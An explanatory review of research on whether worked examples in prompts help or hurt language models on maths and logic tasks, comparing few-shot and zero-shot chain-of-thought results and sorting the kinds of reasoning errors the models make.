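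They then replaced the solutions with ones by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1 writes long solutions and checks itself often. For a question about a mother and daughter doing a 360-piece puzzle at 4 and 2 pieces a minute, it rereads the sentence about the mother's speed before adding the rates and getting one hour. Examples like these generally did better than the usual eight, and in a few settings they beat zero-shot CoT, as when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH. But the gains were small and irregular, and the models didn't start checking their own work as R1 does.

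### Models that still benefit

Worked examples considerably raised the accuracy of three models in the study: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. The marking was already correct here, so the layout of the answers can't explain the gains. Model size doesn't fully explain them either, because Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples, although it has about a fifth as many parameters as Qwen-7B, an earlier model in the same family. Cheng and colleagues think the newer models learned step-by-step solutions during training, while the older ones need to see some in the prompt.

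That explanation is plausible, but it leaves open how the examples help these models. A weak model may be poor at following the instruction to reason step by step and need a demonstration to write steps at all. Or it may write steps readily but need a better method. Testing these three models with the invalid examples of Wang and colleagues would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Base models are another exception. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 75.8% on MATH with eight examples and 70.6% without, while the instruction-tuned version scored 81.3% with examples and 81.6% without. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions such as putting the answer in a box, so the 5-point gain may again come partly from the examples showing the answer format.

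The paper's headline claim, that examples don't improve the reasoning of strong models, also needs care because it is true by definition. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues define a strong model as one that does better with zero-shot CoT than with few-shot CoT. The substantive finding is that nearly all the recent models they tested meet this definition, including some with only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters.

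### Other comparisons

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, ran an independent test on GSM8K with three models from 2024, including Mathstral, which Mistral trained for mathematics. The team drew the examples at random from the training set and averaged the scores over ten draws. They marked the replies in two ways, by searching for the special marker that precedes the answer in GSM8K's own solutions and by asking the model afterwards for the final number alone.

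| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| 1 training example, marker search | 60.8 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| 16 training examples, marker search | 72.2 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| 1 training example, model asked for its answer | 72.2 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| 16 training examples, model asked for its answer | 72.3 | 84.5 | 79.3 |
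| 16 of the model's own correct solutions | 85.2 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

The Llama column isolates the effect of writing out steps. With the question alone, Llama sometimes gave an answer first and then tried to justify it. A single training example added about 11 points, and the phrase added 14. The example therefore did roughly what the phrase did, slightly less well.

With one example, the marker search found the answer in almost none of Qwen's replies, although the model was right 87% of the time. With 16 examples, it found the answer in nearly all of them. When Pushkin and colleagues added an instruction about the answer format, one example was enough to raise the marker-search score to 83.3%. Models thus learn layout from examples, but they need fewer examples when a one-sentence instruction specifies the format.

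In the experiment behind the last row, each model's examples were its own correct solutions, written when prompted with the step-by-step phrase, so they introduced no foreign style. Compared with the phrase alone, they changed accuracy by −0.9 points for Mathstral, +0.7 for Qwen and +3.0 for Llama. Llama's gain appeared only with 16 examples. With one to eight, its accuracy stayed within a point of the phrase alone. Examples from the training set did worse than the phrase for all three models, and much worse for Mathstral. The next section covers other cases of harm.

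Singh and colleagues tested nine models with eight worked examples and with none. Average accuracy with and without examples was 89.57% and 89.86% on GSM8K questions, 87.06% and 87.57% on paraphrases of them, and 87.09% and 86.23% on GSM-Symbolic. The differences are all under one point, and accuracy was higher with examples only on GSM-Symbolic. The averages could hide a gain for one model and a loss for another, but they rule out a large benefit for all nine. The flagship models of late 2026 score so close to 100% on GSM8K that the test could hardly detect a benefit from examples.

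### Do models ignore the examples?

Cheng and colleagues go a step further and conclude that strong models tend to ignore worked examples. They offer two kinds of evidence.

The first is a set of noise tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The tests replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", shuffled the words, or replaced every word. In most settings accuracy hardly changed, and the largest model did as well or slightly better with half the tokens replaced. But in the noisy prompts that were printed, only the solutions are damaged. Each example keeps its question and the instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. The prompts therefore still showed the model what kind of problem to expect and repeated the request for steps several times. The tests show that strong models can do without the solutions, but not that they ignore them when they are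 present.

The second is a picture of attention in Qwen2.5-7B. In each layer of a model, units called attention heads give every earlier token a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the token contributes to the current calculation. For one randomly chosen GSM8K question, one head in the final layer gave lower weights to the tokens of the examples than to those of the instruction and the test question. In the other layers, the weights averaged over all heads showed a similar pattern.

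Low attention weights on the worked examples are weak evidence that the examples don't affect the answer. Eight examples contain hundreds of tokens, and many small weights can add up. The test question also comes after the examples, so by the final layer its tokens may already carry information drawn from them in earlier layers. A head that attends only to the question could still use that information.

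The paper's error counts are the best evidence against the claim that the model ignores worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B got almost the same GSM8K score with zero-shot CoT as with eight examples. The experiments used greedy decoding, so if the model had ignored the examples, it should have made nearly the same mistakes both times. It got 91 questions wrong under both prompts, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them. Adding examples therefore changed the outcome on 183 questions, about one in seven, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

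This doesn't prove that the model made good use of the examples. Almost any text added to a prompt can change a model's solution, and the paper has no control, such as a reworded zero-shot prompt, to show how many answers would change anyway. Cheng and colleagues attribute the changes to small influences of the examples on the model's internal calculations. Still, so many changed results show that the examples do affect the model's output. The balance of 92 to 91 also leaves the true gain uncertain by about 2 points either way.

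Other experiments show directly that models respond to what examples contain. Qwen2.5-7B gradually picked up GSM8K's answer marker as the number of examples grew. Examples that give only the answer make recent models stop writing out their working. *DeepSEA* (2026), a test in Southeast Asian languages, suggests that this is why three such examples lowered scores in mathematics and science. Reasoning models are also affected. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), when an example is worded like the question, a model often treats the two as the same problem and copies the example's intermediate steps, and sometimes its conclusion.

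## When worked examples lower accuracy

A worked example can be entirely correct and still make a model less accurate than having no example. This has happened when the example resembled the question so closely that the model copied from it, when the example differed from the question in a misleading way, and when its working was shorter than the question needed. Most of the evidence comes from tasks outside school mathematics, such as competition problems and logic puzzles, so it is stronger evidence that these effects exist than of their size on problems like the biscuit one.

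### Copying from a look-alike problem

*From Harm to Help* tested whether reasoning models benefit from worked examples that closely resemble the test question. The team drew on about 114,000 solved problems and used long solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as examples. For each test question, a search program found the solved problems most similar in wording and meaning, and the team put one or more of them before the question.

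The study tested five models. Three came from the Qwen3 family, and the other two had been trained on R1's solutions, so the examples should have matched the style of their training data. The questions came from AIME 2025, a competition for strong American secondary-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Worked examples lowered accuracy for every model on both AIME and GPQA. On AIME, accuracy fell by about 6 to 16 points with one example and by as much as 35 with three. The losses on GPQA were smaller, at 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

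AIME problems are far harder than those in GSM8K. There are only 30 of them, so a loss of 6 points is about two questions. On GSM8K, Singh and colleagues found that accuracy with eight ordinary examples differed by less than a point from accuracy with none, but they did not choose examples to resemble each question.

The length of the examples may also explain part of the loss. In the examples chosen for AIME, the working averaged about 6,100 tokens and the written answer another 750. The longest example ran to 13,800 tokens. Three examples of average length take up roughly 21,000 tokens. The team reports a limit of 32,000 tokens, and if that limit applied to these runs, a model had about 11,000 left for its own solution.

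#### What the models copied

The team found two kinds of failure in the wrong solutions. In one, the model copied from the worked example. An AIME question asks about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The example also used the digits 1 to 8, but its task was to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups with sums of about 18. The model carried this over and stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

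That claim is true because the eight digits add up to 36, divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, and 18 and 18 is the only possible split. But the model took the claim from a different problem instead of deriving it from the divisibility rule, and it ignored the requirement that the last digit be even.

Suppose a school mathematics prompt contains the paint exemplar, in which 2 litres cover 10 square metres, so 35 square metres take 35 × 0.2 = 7 litres. The new question is how many square metres 35 litres would cover. Nearly every word and number matches the exemplar, and a model that copied its steps would answer 7. The correct answer is 35 × 5 = 175 square metres.

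In the other failure, the model missed the useful part of the example. One AIME question concerns 16 chairs in a row, where nobody may sit between two occupied chairs. In the example, a similar puzzle was solved by listing every forbidden pair of neighbours. Listing every forbidden triple (chairs 1, 2 and 3, then 2, 3 and 4, and so on) would have worked here too. The model made no list and assumed that no two neighbouring chairs could both be occupied, which is a much stricter rule.

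These cases show how an example can mislead a model, but they don't establish that similarity caused the overall loss of accuracy. That would require a comparison with equally long examples on unrelated problems, and the team doesn't report one.

#### Removing the example before the answer

An example can interfere with a reasoning model twice, once in the working and once in the answer. If x is the question, D the examples, z the working and y the answer, then

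p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D).

The first factor is the probability of the working, and the second is the probability of the answer given that working. Both depend on D. The team removed D from the second factor by letting a model write its working with the example in the prompt, then deleting the example and asking for an answer based only on the question and the working. On both AIME and GPQA, two models were more accurate this way than with the ordinary one-example prompt, but still less accurate than with no example. Some of the harm therefore occurs while the model writes its answer, and the rest occurs earlier, while it writes the working.

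The team's full remedy, Insight-to-Solve, further separates the example's solution from the new one. The model first compares the two questions without solving either. It then reads the example's solution and uses the comparison to extract only the strategies likely to transfer. Finally, it solves the new question using those strategies, without seeing the example's solution. An extended version lets the model criticise and revise its working for up to three rounds.

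| AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | No example | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote over 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

The procedure turned a loss in accuracy into a gain, but the gain is hard to attribute to the examples. Taking the most common answer from 32 independent attempts (last column) did slightly better for all three models, with what the team considers a roughly comparable amount of computation. The revision scores are also slightly inflated, because each is from the model's best round. Qwen3-1.7B peaked after one round and fell to 40.7% after two. The basic procedure beat a vote over three attempts by 1.3 to 2.7 points, which is less than one question out of 30.

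### Examples that differ from the question

An example with a correct answer can also mislead if it is the wrong sort of problem. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, altered the questions in a prompt's examples but kept every example correct. One of their mathematics examples starts with 4 marbles, adds 7 more and asks for the total. In the altered version, the first marbles weigh 50 kg and the full collection weighs 100 kg. The answer is still 11, and the printed solution is the same.

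The study tested three sizes of Llama 2, a model family from 2023, with 16 worked examples before each question. It altered none, some or all of the examples, picked at random, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Questions | Model | No examples altered (%) | Half altered (%) | All altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Llama 2 7B | 79.0 | 77.9 | 69.6 |
| Simple | Llama 2 13B | 77.4 | 77.1 | 78.9 |
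| Simple | Llama 2 70B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| Complex | Llama 2 7B | 50.5 | 45.1 | 28.2 |
| Complex | Llama 2 13B | 55.9 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| Complex | Llama 2 70B | 53.4 | 53.5 | 55.9 |

The smallest model lost 22 points on the complex questions when every example contained irrelevant numbers. The 13B model lost nothing on either the simple or the complex questions. The largest model lost about 6 points on the simple questions and none on the complex ones, so size alone doesn't explain which models lose accuracy. Qiu and colleagues note that scores on the simple questions may depend on following the answer format as much as on reasoning, which would also explain why the 7B model beat the 70B model there.

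These mathematics results cover only one old model family. For some models, altered examples were worse than clean ones. The results don't include scores without examples, so they don't show whether altered examples were worse than none.

The evidence that correct exemplars can be worse than none comes from the other tasks. In one, models labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 32 exemplars in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues replaced "I can say" with "I can't say" in some of the exemplars and changed the labels to match, so every exemplar stayed correct. Llama 2 7B labelled 96.4% of ordinary reviews correctly without exemplars and practically all of them with 32 ordinary exemplars. With the altered set, it scored 56.9%, not far above guessing.

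Merely disrupting the prompt lowered accuracy much less. When the team replaced all the exemplar reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", the same model still scored 85.6%. The model evidently learned something from the altered exemplars that did not hold for ordinary reviews.

#### When the mismatch disappears

If accuracy falls because the exemplars don't match the questions, altered exemplars should help on altered questions. Qiu and colleagues tested this with the film reviews. For 11 of their 15 models, replacing ordinary exemplars with altered ones raised accuracy on altered reviews. Three models, two of them the smallest in their families, did worse, and one didn't change.

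Accuracy can depend heavily on how well the exemplars match the test items. On altered reviews, Qwen2.5-32B scored 79.1% with no exemplars, 37.3% with ordinary exemplars and 99.2% with altered ones. The ordinary exemplars lowered its accuracy by about 42 points, even though they would not normally be considered faulty.

Exemplars with distracting details can lower accuracy in one experiment and raise it in another if only the second experiment's questions contain such details. But these exemplars don't always help with distracting questions in mathematics. In GSM-Symbolic, exemplars that showed how to ignore an irrelevant fact did not help Llama 3 8B on questions of the same kind.

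Qiu and colleagues explain their results in terms of how much weight a model gives to each exemplar. If the weights w add up to 1, the altered exemplars have a total weight of

m = sum of w over the altered exemplars.

Altering 8 of 32 equally weighted exemplars makes m equal to 0.25. If those 8 are the nearest to the question and the model gives nearer exemplars more weight, m is above 0.25. Ordinary questions become harder as m rises, and altered questions usually become easier.

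This account fits the results for Llama 2 7B. With 28 of the 32 film-review exemplars altered, it scored 72.9% when they were in random positions and 58.1% when they came last, next to the question. But Llama 3.1 8B did worse when the altered exemplars came first, so there is no general rule about where to put the most relevant example. The weights also only describe the results, since the team did not measure them inside the models.

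This kind of mismatch affects larger recent models less. On logic puzzles with eight worked examples, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B lost at most 1.3 points when every example contained distracting facts in a shuffled order. Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.9 points on the hardest puzzles, which put it slightly below its score with no examples. Qiu and colleagues didn't run the newer models on mathematics, though word problems would probably not give them more trouble than the puzzles did.

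### Examples that shorten the working

Worked examples also show a model how much to write. A base model is likely to follow five two-line solutions with another two-line solution, even if the new problem needs twenty lines. In the extreme case, examples that gave only the answer stopped many recent models from writing steps on GSM8K.

In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight base model, Yandex varied the length of the reasoning in the worked examples for MATH-500. Longer examples generally raised accuracy for both Yandex's model and other companies' base models, although the effect differed from model to model. Yandex then chose examples with extended reasoning for its standard MATH-500 test.

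The Yandex team found that examples could limit how long a model reasoned on harder problems, so it removed them. Without examples, base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a great deal between attempts, so the team counted a problem as solved if any one of 8 or 32 attempts was right. This score is a poor guide to accuracy on a single attempt. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 97% of problems within 32 attempts, because 1 − 0.9^32 ≈ 0.97.

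One programming test, LiveCodeBench, allows a rough comparison, because Yandex ran it both ways and reported single-attempt scores.

| Base model | One worked example (%) | No examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |

Removing the example helped Yandex's model, made little difference to Qwen's and hurt Nvidia's Nemotron. The runs also used different sampling settings, so the example isn't the only thing that changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base depended even more on examples. It scored 38.1% on this test with one example and close to zero on the hard problems without any, though it solved 80.7% of MATH-500 when it had examples. A base model evidently must learn to produce long solutions on its own before it can do without examples.

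#### Developers' advice

Developers of reasoning models warn against the usual prompts. According to *From Harm to Help*, DeepSeek was concerned that its reasoning models were sensitive to the prompt and that standard worked examples might lower their scores, so it evaluated them without examples. OpenAI recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts with its reasoning models. That advice is mainly about telling a model to reason step by step, and it applies to worked examples only by extension.

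One explanation for the warnings is that the examples in common use were written for the weaker models of 2022, and a four-line solution may hold back a model that would otherwise write several thousand tokens. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell in the AIME experiment, which used long solutions from a strong reasoning model.

Worked examples don't lower accuracy for every reasoning model either. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on computer-generated puzzles that mix logic with arithmetic. With three worked examples, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 95.60% to 95.65% and GPT-5 mini's from 96.35% to 96.85%, though neither model had much room to improve.

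### When the rule is new

Examples are most useful when they contain information the model can't get elsewhere. Examples for an ordinary word problem contain very little of it, since a recent model can already work out the cost of six pens. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, so that examples do contain information the model lacks.

They took calculations from GSM8K's solutions, such as 15 + 4 = 19, and altered them in nine ways. One rule adds a fixed number, such as 5, to every result, so 15 + 4 becomes 24. Other rules swap the meanings of the operation signs, reverse the digits of every number or give the result in another number base. They told the model that the notation had changed but not how. The exemplars showed altered calculations and their results without any working, and the model had to infer the rule.

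| Accuracy (%) | No exemplars | 8 exemplars | 512 exemplars | Rule stated, no exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 51.3 | 81.7 |

Without exemplars, the models gave the ordinary answer and were right only when it happened to match the correct one, as with 2 + 2, which is still 4 if the plus sign means multiplication. Eight exemplars raised GPT-5's accuracy by 54 points, far more than worked examples have added to any recent model on GSM8K.

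The last column shows that a sentence stating the rule usually worked better still. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B scored much higher with the rule and no exemplars than with 512 exemplars and no rule. Only GPT-5 scored higher with 512 exemplars than with the stated rule.

A few exemplars often fit more than one rule. If 11 + 2 = 18, the rule might be to add 5 to every result, or the digit 2 might stand for 7. When O'Brien and colleagues also gave credit for answers based on a different rule that fitted every exemplar, GPT-5's accuracy with one exemplar rose by 59 points. With 16 or more exemplars, this change added almost nothing, because few other rules still fitted.

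Adding exemplars didn't always help. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply beyond 128 exemplars. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, never gained much from them and was less accurate with 512 than with none.

Exemplars can teach a model a new notation quickly but are much less effective at overriding one it already knows. When the operation signs were replaced with arbitrary letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4, Qwen2.5-72B reached 96.4% accuracy with eight exemplars. When the familiar signs stayed but changed meaning, it reached only about 29%. In a classroom, this favours stating an unusual convention outright, such as rounding every answer up to a whole box, and adding an example or two to show how to apply it.

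#### Rules already in the question

The LogiNumSynth puzzles also use rules that no model has seen before, but each question states all the rules it needs. A question might give Dave's coldness as 4 and a rule that one person's score is three times another person's score, minus 9, then ask for someone's score on some attribute. Liu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning both with and without examples, so the examples could only demonstrate the method.

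Adding three examples raised a model's average accuracy by at most 2.3 points and lowered it for 15 of the 29 models. Qwen2.5-14B fell the most, from 61.9% to 42.2%. Phi-4-mini fell from 27.6% to 10.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, fell from 86.4% to 77.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the examples show how to approach a puzzle but can also draw attention away from the one being solved.

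Some of these differences probably have little to do with reasoning. On puzzles with hard logic and easy numbers, Qwen2.5-14B scored 59.4% without examples, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.8%. The larger model's much lower score suggests that the marking program couldn't read its replies or that the replies ended too early. The overall pattern is still clear enough, because no model gained much from worked examples.

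The value of stating a rule, compared with giving examples, depends on how precise and trustworthy the statement is. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measured this in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, using a simple estimation task unrelated to school mathematics. A model saw a few numbers scattered around a hidden average, with a standard deviation of 60, and had to predict the next one. Some prompts also stated the average to within a standard deviation of 10, which is as precise as averaging (60/10)² = 36 of the numbers.

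With reasoning switched off, every model got less than a third of the possible value from that sentence. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B used it almost perfectly. But when the prompt gave the sentence a 10% chance of being wrong, its value to an ideal predictor fell from about 35 numbers to 5. Most of the remaining value came from checking the sentence against the numbers in the prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding examples to any instruction that might be wrong, so that the model can check it.

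## How the errors differ between formats

Two prompts can give a model the same accuracy but lead it to make different mistakes, which need different fixes. A calculator, for example, can correct bad arithmetic but doesn't help when the model misreads a word problem.

### Five kinds of error

A shop has 72 pens. It sells 10 on Monday and 5 more than that on Tuesday. How many are left? The shop sells 15 on Tuesday and 25 in all, so 72 − 25 = 47 pens are left. The invented replies below show five kinds of error.

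| Error | Working | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | Tuesday: 10 + 5 = 15. Both days: 10 + 15 = 25. Left: 72 − 25 = 57. | 57 |
| Missing step | Tuesday: 10 + 5 = 15. Left: 72 − 15 = 57. | 57 |
| Misread relation | Monday: 10. Tuesday: 5. Both days: 15. Left: 72 − 15 = 57. | 57 |
| Correct working, unreadable answer | Both days: 10 + 15 = 25. Left: 72 − 25 = 47, after 2 days of sales. | 47, but a program that takes the last number reads 2 |
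| Right answer by wrong working | Monday: 10. Tuesday: 5. Both days: 15. Left: 72 − 15 = 47. | 47 |

In the slip, the model fails to borrow a ten. In the missing step, it leaves out Monday's sales, and in the misreading, it takes "5 more than that" to mean 5. All three errors lead to 57. A model that answered directly would write only "57", so a reader couldn't tell which mistake it had made. In the last row, a misreading and a slip cancel out to give the correct answer, 47, and a reader who saw only that answer would notice neither error.

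Direct answers contain no steps, so researchers can compare the two formats only by which problems a model gets wrong. Kojima and colleagues did this for PaLM 540B on GSM8K, without exemplars. The model solved 35.3% of the problems only when it wrote steps, 4.8% only when it answered directly, 7.7% both ways and 52.1% neither way. Writing steps let PaLM solve many more problems overall, but it then missed more than a third of those it could answer directly. Some of these misses were not mathematical errors, because the step-by-step phrase sometimes made PaLM produce only blank lines.

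Some of the correct direct answers may also have been lucky. In one problem, Marissa has walked 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in 2 hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. She has one hour left, so she needs to walk the remaining 6 miles at 6 miles per hour. PaLM's direct answer was 6, but when it wrote out its steps, it allowed 1.5 hours for the remaining distance and answered 4. The direct answer is weak evidence that the model had worked out the speed, because 6 is also the number of miles left.

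### Hand counts from 2022

Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong GSM8K solutions that LaMDA 137B had written after seeing worked examples. They sorted the solutions by the smallest change that would correct the working.

| Change needed | Share of the 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the arithmetic | 8% | 3 bushes × 25 roses × 8 thorns = 300 (should be 600) |
| Replace a number in an equation | 16% | Pay for 15 hours a week over 50 weeks, with the hours written as 15 × 30 because the hourly rate is $30 |
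| Add one step | 22% | One recipe has 20 instructions and another has twice as many. The reply gives 40 for both together (should be 60) |
| Rewrite much of the solution | 54% | Of 110 coins, 30 more are gold than silver. The reply gives 30 gold coins (should be 70) |

The first three rows make up the 46% of solutions that were nearly right. Nearly all of the 27 solutions in the last row misread the problem, and 8 of the 27 were also incoherent, with statements that didn't follow from earlier ones.

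Arithmetic was the only fault in 8% of the wrong solutions. Another 34% had arithmetic errors alongside other faults, so 42% contained bad arithmetic, but a calculator would have corrected only the 8%. This fits the small gains on GSM8K when the team gave its models a calculator.

They also read 50 solutions with correct final answers. They report in the main text that two of these were right by coincidence, but list only one in the appendix. In that problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA calculated that each group had 12 penguins and gave 12 as the answer without subtracting the two groups from 36, which also leaves 12.

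Correct answers with faulty working are rare when the answer can be any number and more common when the model picks from a list. Kojima and colleagues found faulty working behind 6% of the correct answers they checked on MultiArith and 22% of those on CommonsenseQA, which offers five options per question. Most of the faulty CommonsenseQA replies named several options, and the marking program happened to take the right one.

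Wei and colleagues sorted 45 errors by PaLM 62B into 20 misreadings, 18 solutions with one step missing and 7 other errors, such as invented facts and repetitive text. PaLM 540B fixed a substantial part of each group. For example, when a 4-foot wire was cut into 6-inch pieces, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8. The smaller model also left a $4 tip out of a grocery bill, and the larger one included it. Because the comparison covered only problems that the smaller model had got wrong, it could not show whether the larger model made new errors.

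### The step-by-step phrase and worked examples

The best evidence on how errors differ between formats comes from Kojima and colleagues, who ran text-davinci-002 on the 600 problems of MultiArith. They sorted 50 of the 128 wrong replies to "Let's think step by step" and all 42 wrong replies to prompts with eight worked examples. The last two columns below scale their percentages to the whole test.

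| Error | Share with phrase (%) | Share with examples (%) | Estimated number with phrase | Number with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | 8 | 26 | 10 | 11 |
| One missing step | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| One unnecessary step | 10 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Wrong number in an equation | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| More complicated logical error | 40 | 36 | 51 | 15 |
| Commonsense mistake | 10 | 24 | 13 | 10 |
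| Factual mistake | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 20 | 2 | 26 | 1 |

By the estimated numbers, calculation slips were about equally common in both formats. Their share of the errors tripled with worked examples because nearly every other kind of error became rarer. The estimate for the phrase is rough because it scales up only four slips in 50 replies, and the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 25.

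After worked examples, the model tended to put several operations into one equation and get it wrong. For 5 roses and 5 daisies at $6 each, it wrote 5 × 6 + 5 × 6 = 60 + 30 = 90. With the phrase, it calculated $30 for the roses and $30 for the daisies separately, and got the correct total of $60.

The phrase "Let's think step by step" led the model to continue past the correct answer more often than worked examples did. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at $9 each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel, and the question is how much he spent on the ride. With the phrase, the model correctly calculated 9 × 9 = 81, but then subtracted this from the $117 he paid for all the tickets and answered 36. With worked examples, it stopped at 81. The examples probably helped here by showing where a solution ends.

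The "other" errors were also mostly failures to produce a normal solution. In some, the model restated the question without calculating anything. In one, it introduced algebra for a two-step problem and ran out of space. Such replies made up 10 of the 50 for the phrase but only one of the 42 for worked examples. This supports the view that examples helped 2022 models largely by showing them what a solution looks like.

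Worked examples did much less to prevent commonsense mistakes, most of which involve misreading the situation. In one problem, Kaleb buys 14 boxes of chocolates with 6 pieces in each and gives 5 boxes to his brother. After worked examples, the model subtracted 5 pieces from the total of 84 and answered 79. With the phrase, it subtracted 5 boxes, or 30 pieces, and got 54. But the phrase led to a mistake on another problem, in which Jerry carries 8 trays at a time and has to collect 9 from one table and 7 from another. The model counted two trips to one table and one to the other, although Jerry can carry all 16 trays in two trips.

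### Asking for a plan

If models leave out steps, asking them to plan first might help. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model. (This Wang is neither of the two cited in earlier sections.) They instructed the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out step by step. A longer version of the prompt added instructions to pick out the relevant quantities, calculate intermediate results and take care with the arithmetic.

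They ran each instruction on the same 100 GSM8K problems and sorted the wrong answers.

| Instruction | Calculation slips | Missing steps | Misreadings and incoherence | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 7 | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| Plan, then solve | 7 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| Plan, with detailed instructions | 5 | 7 | 27 | 39 |

The numbers are errors per 100 problems. Misreadings were equally common under both prompts, but they made up 59% of the wrong answers under the ordinary phrase and 69% under the detailed instructions, which produced fewer errors of other kinds.

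Replies had fewer missing steps with planning, as the team had hoped, but the evidence that planning helped is thin. Even if the detailed instructions fixed five missing steps and caused no new ones, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about once in 16 tries. Accuracy on the full GSM8K test rose by only 2.9 points. However, the team found that replies containing a plan tended to have fewer slips and missing steps, as one would expect if planning helped.

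A plan is unlikely to correct misreadings. A model that misread Tuesday's pen sales as 5 would put that figure into its plan and then follow the plan correctly. Wang and colleagues listed misreadings as the main problem their method left unsolved.

### Solutions that people rated

Teachers would care about other faults besides a wrong final answer. For *Prompt the problem* (Schorcht, Buchholtz and Baumanns, 2024), trained student teachers rated 1,080 ChatGPT conversations from autumn 2023. Three versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with a link to the Wolfram calculation service) answered three problems under four kinds of prompt, 30 times for each combination. The raters judged each solution yes or no on six criteria, including whether it was correct, whether it was clear and whether it showed a problem-solving strategy.

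The four prompts were the problem alone, the problem with a request to go step by step, the problem with an instruction to ask for any information ChatGPT needed, and the problem preceded by a similar one and its solution. The choice of prompt had no significant effect on whether solutions were correct or clear, but the choice of model did, with GPT-4 performing much better than GPT-3.5. ChatGPT probably wrote out its working even when given only the problem, so asking for steps would have added little.

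Prompts did affect whether a solution showed a strategy. The prompt with a solved example did significantly worse on this than the step-by-step prompt and the prompt that invited questions. Schorcht and colleagues suggest that some of their examples were too different from the problems, especially for a puzzle about giving away apples at seven gates.

That explanation doesn't fit well, because the strategy ratings differed significantly between conditions only on a different problem, which had a very similar example. The problem was to measure exactly 6 quarts of water with a 4-quart and a 9-quart pail. The example asked for 5 quarts, and its one-sentence solution was to fill the large pail and pour off as much as the small one holds. Getting 6 quarts takes several more moves. A more likely explanation is that the one-sentence solution led ChatGPT to describe less of its own approach, but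 the study's three problems are too few to settle this.

### Which errors have shrunk

All three kinds of mathematical error have become rarer on GSM8K since 2023, and misreadings have fallen the most in absolute terms. Under the step-by-step phrase, text-davinci-003 made 27 misreadings, 12 missing steps and 7 slips per 100 problems. GPT-4o later solved about 96% of GSM8K in tests by Sprague and colleagues. That leaves only four wrong answers per 100 from errors of any kind, so misreadings must have fallen by at least 23 per 100.

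The scores don't show which kind of error is most common among the four that remain, and up to two of those could be faults in the answer key. GPT-4o did much worse on the same word problems with larger numbers, so arithmetic slips may be rare partly because GSM8K's numbers are small.

Recent error counts mostly concern harder problems. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 230 logical errors, 185 misunderstandings of the problem, 135 errors in arithmetic or algebra and 32 in mathematical concepts, with some solutions containing more than one kind. The paper's categories include the misuse of theorems, which grade-school problems don't require.

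*Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) compared three models on competition mathematics. Calculation errors made up 5% of the mistakes by GPT-4o mini, 11% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 30% of those by DeepSeek. A model that makes few mistakes can have a large share of any one kind, so DeepSeek was not necessarily the worst at calculation. Its percentages would fit a total of just ten wrong answers, three of them calculation errors.

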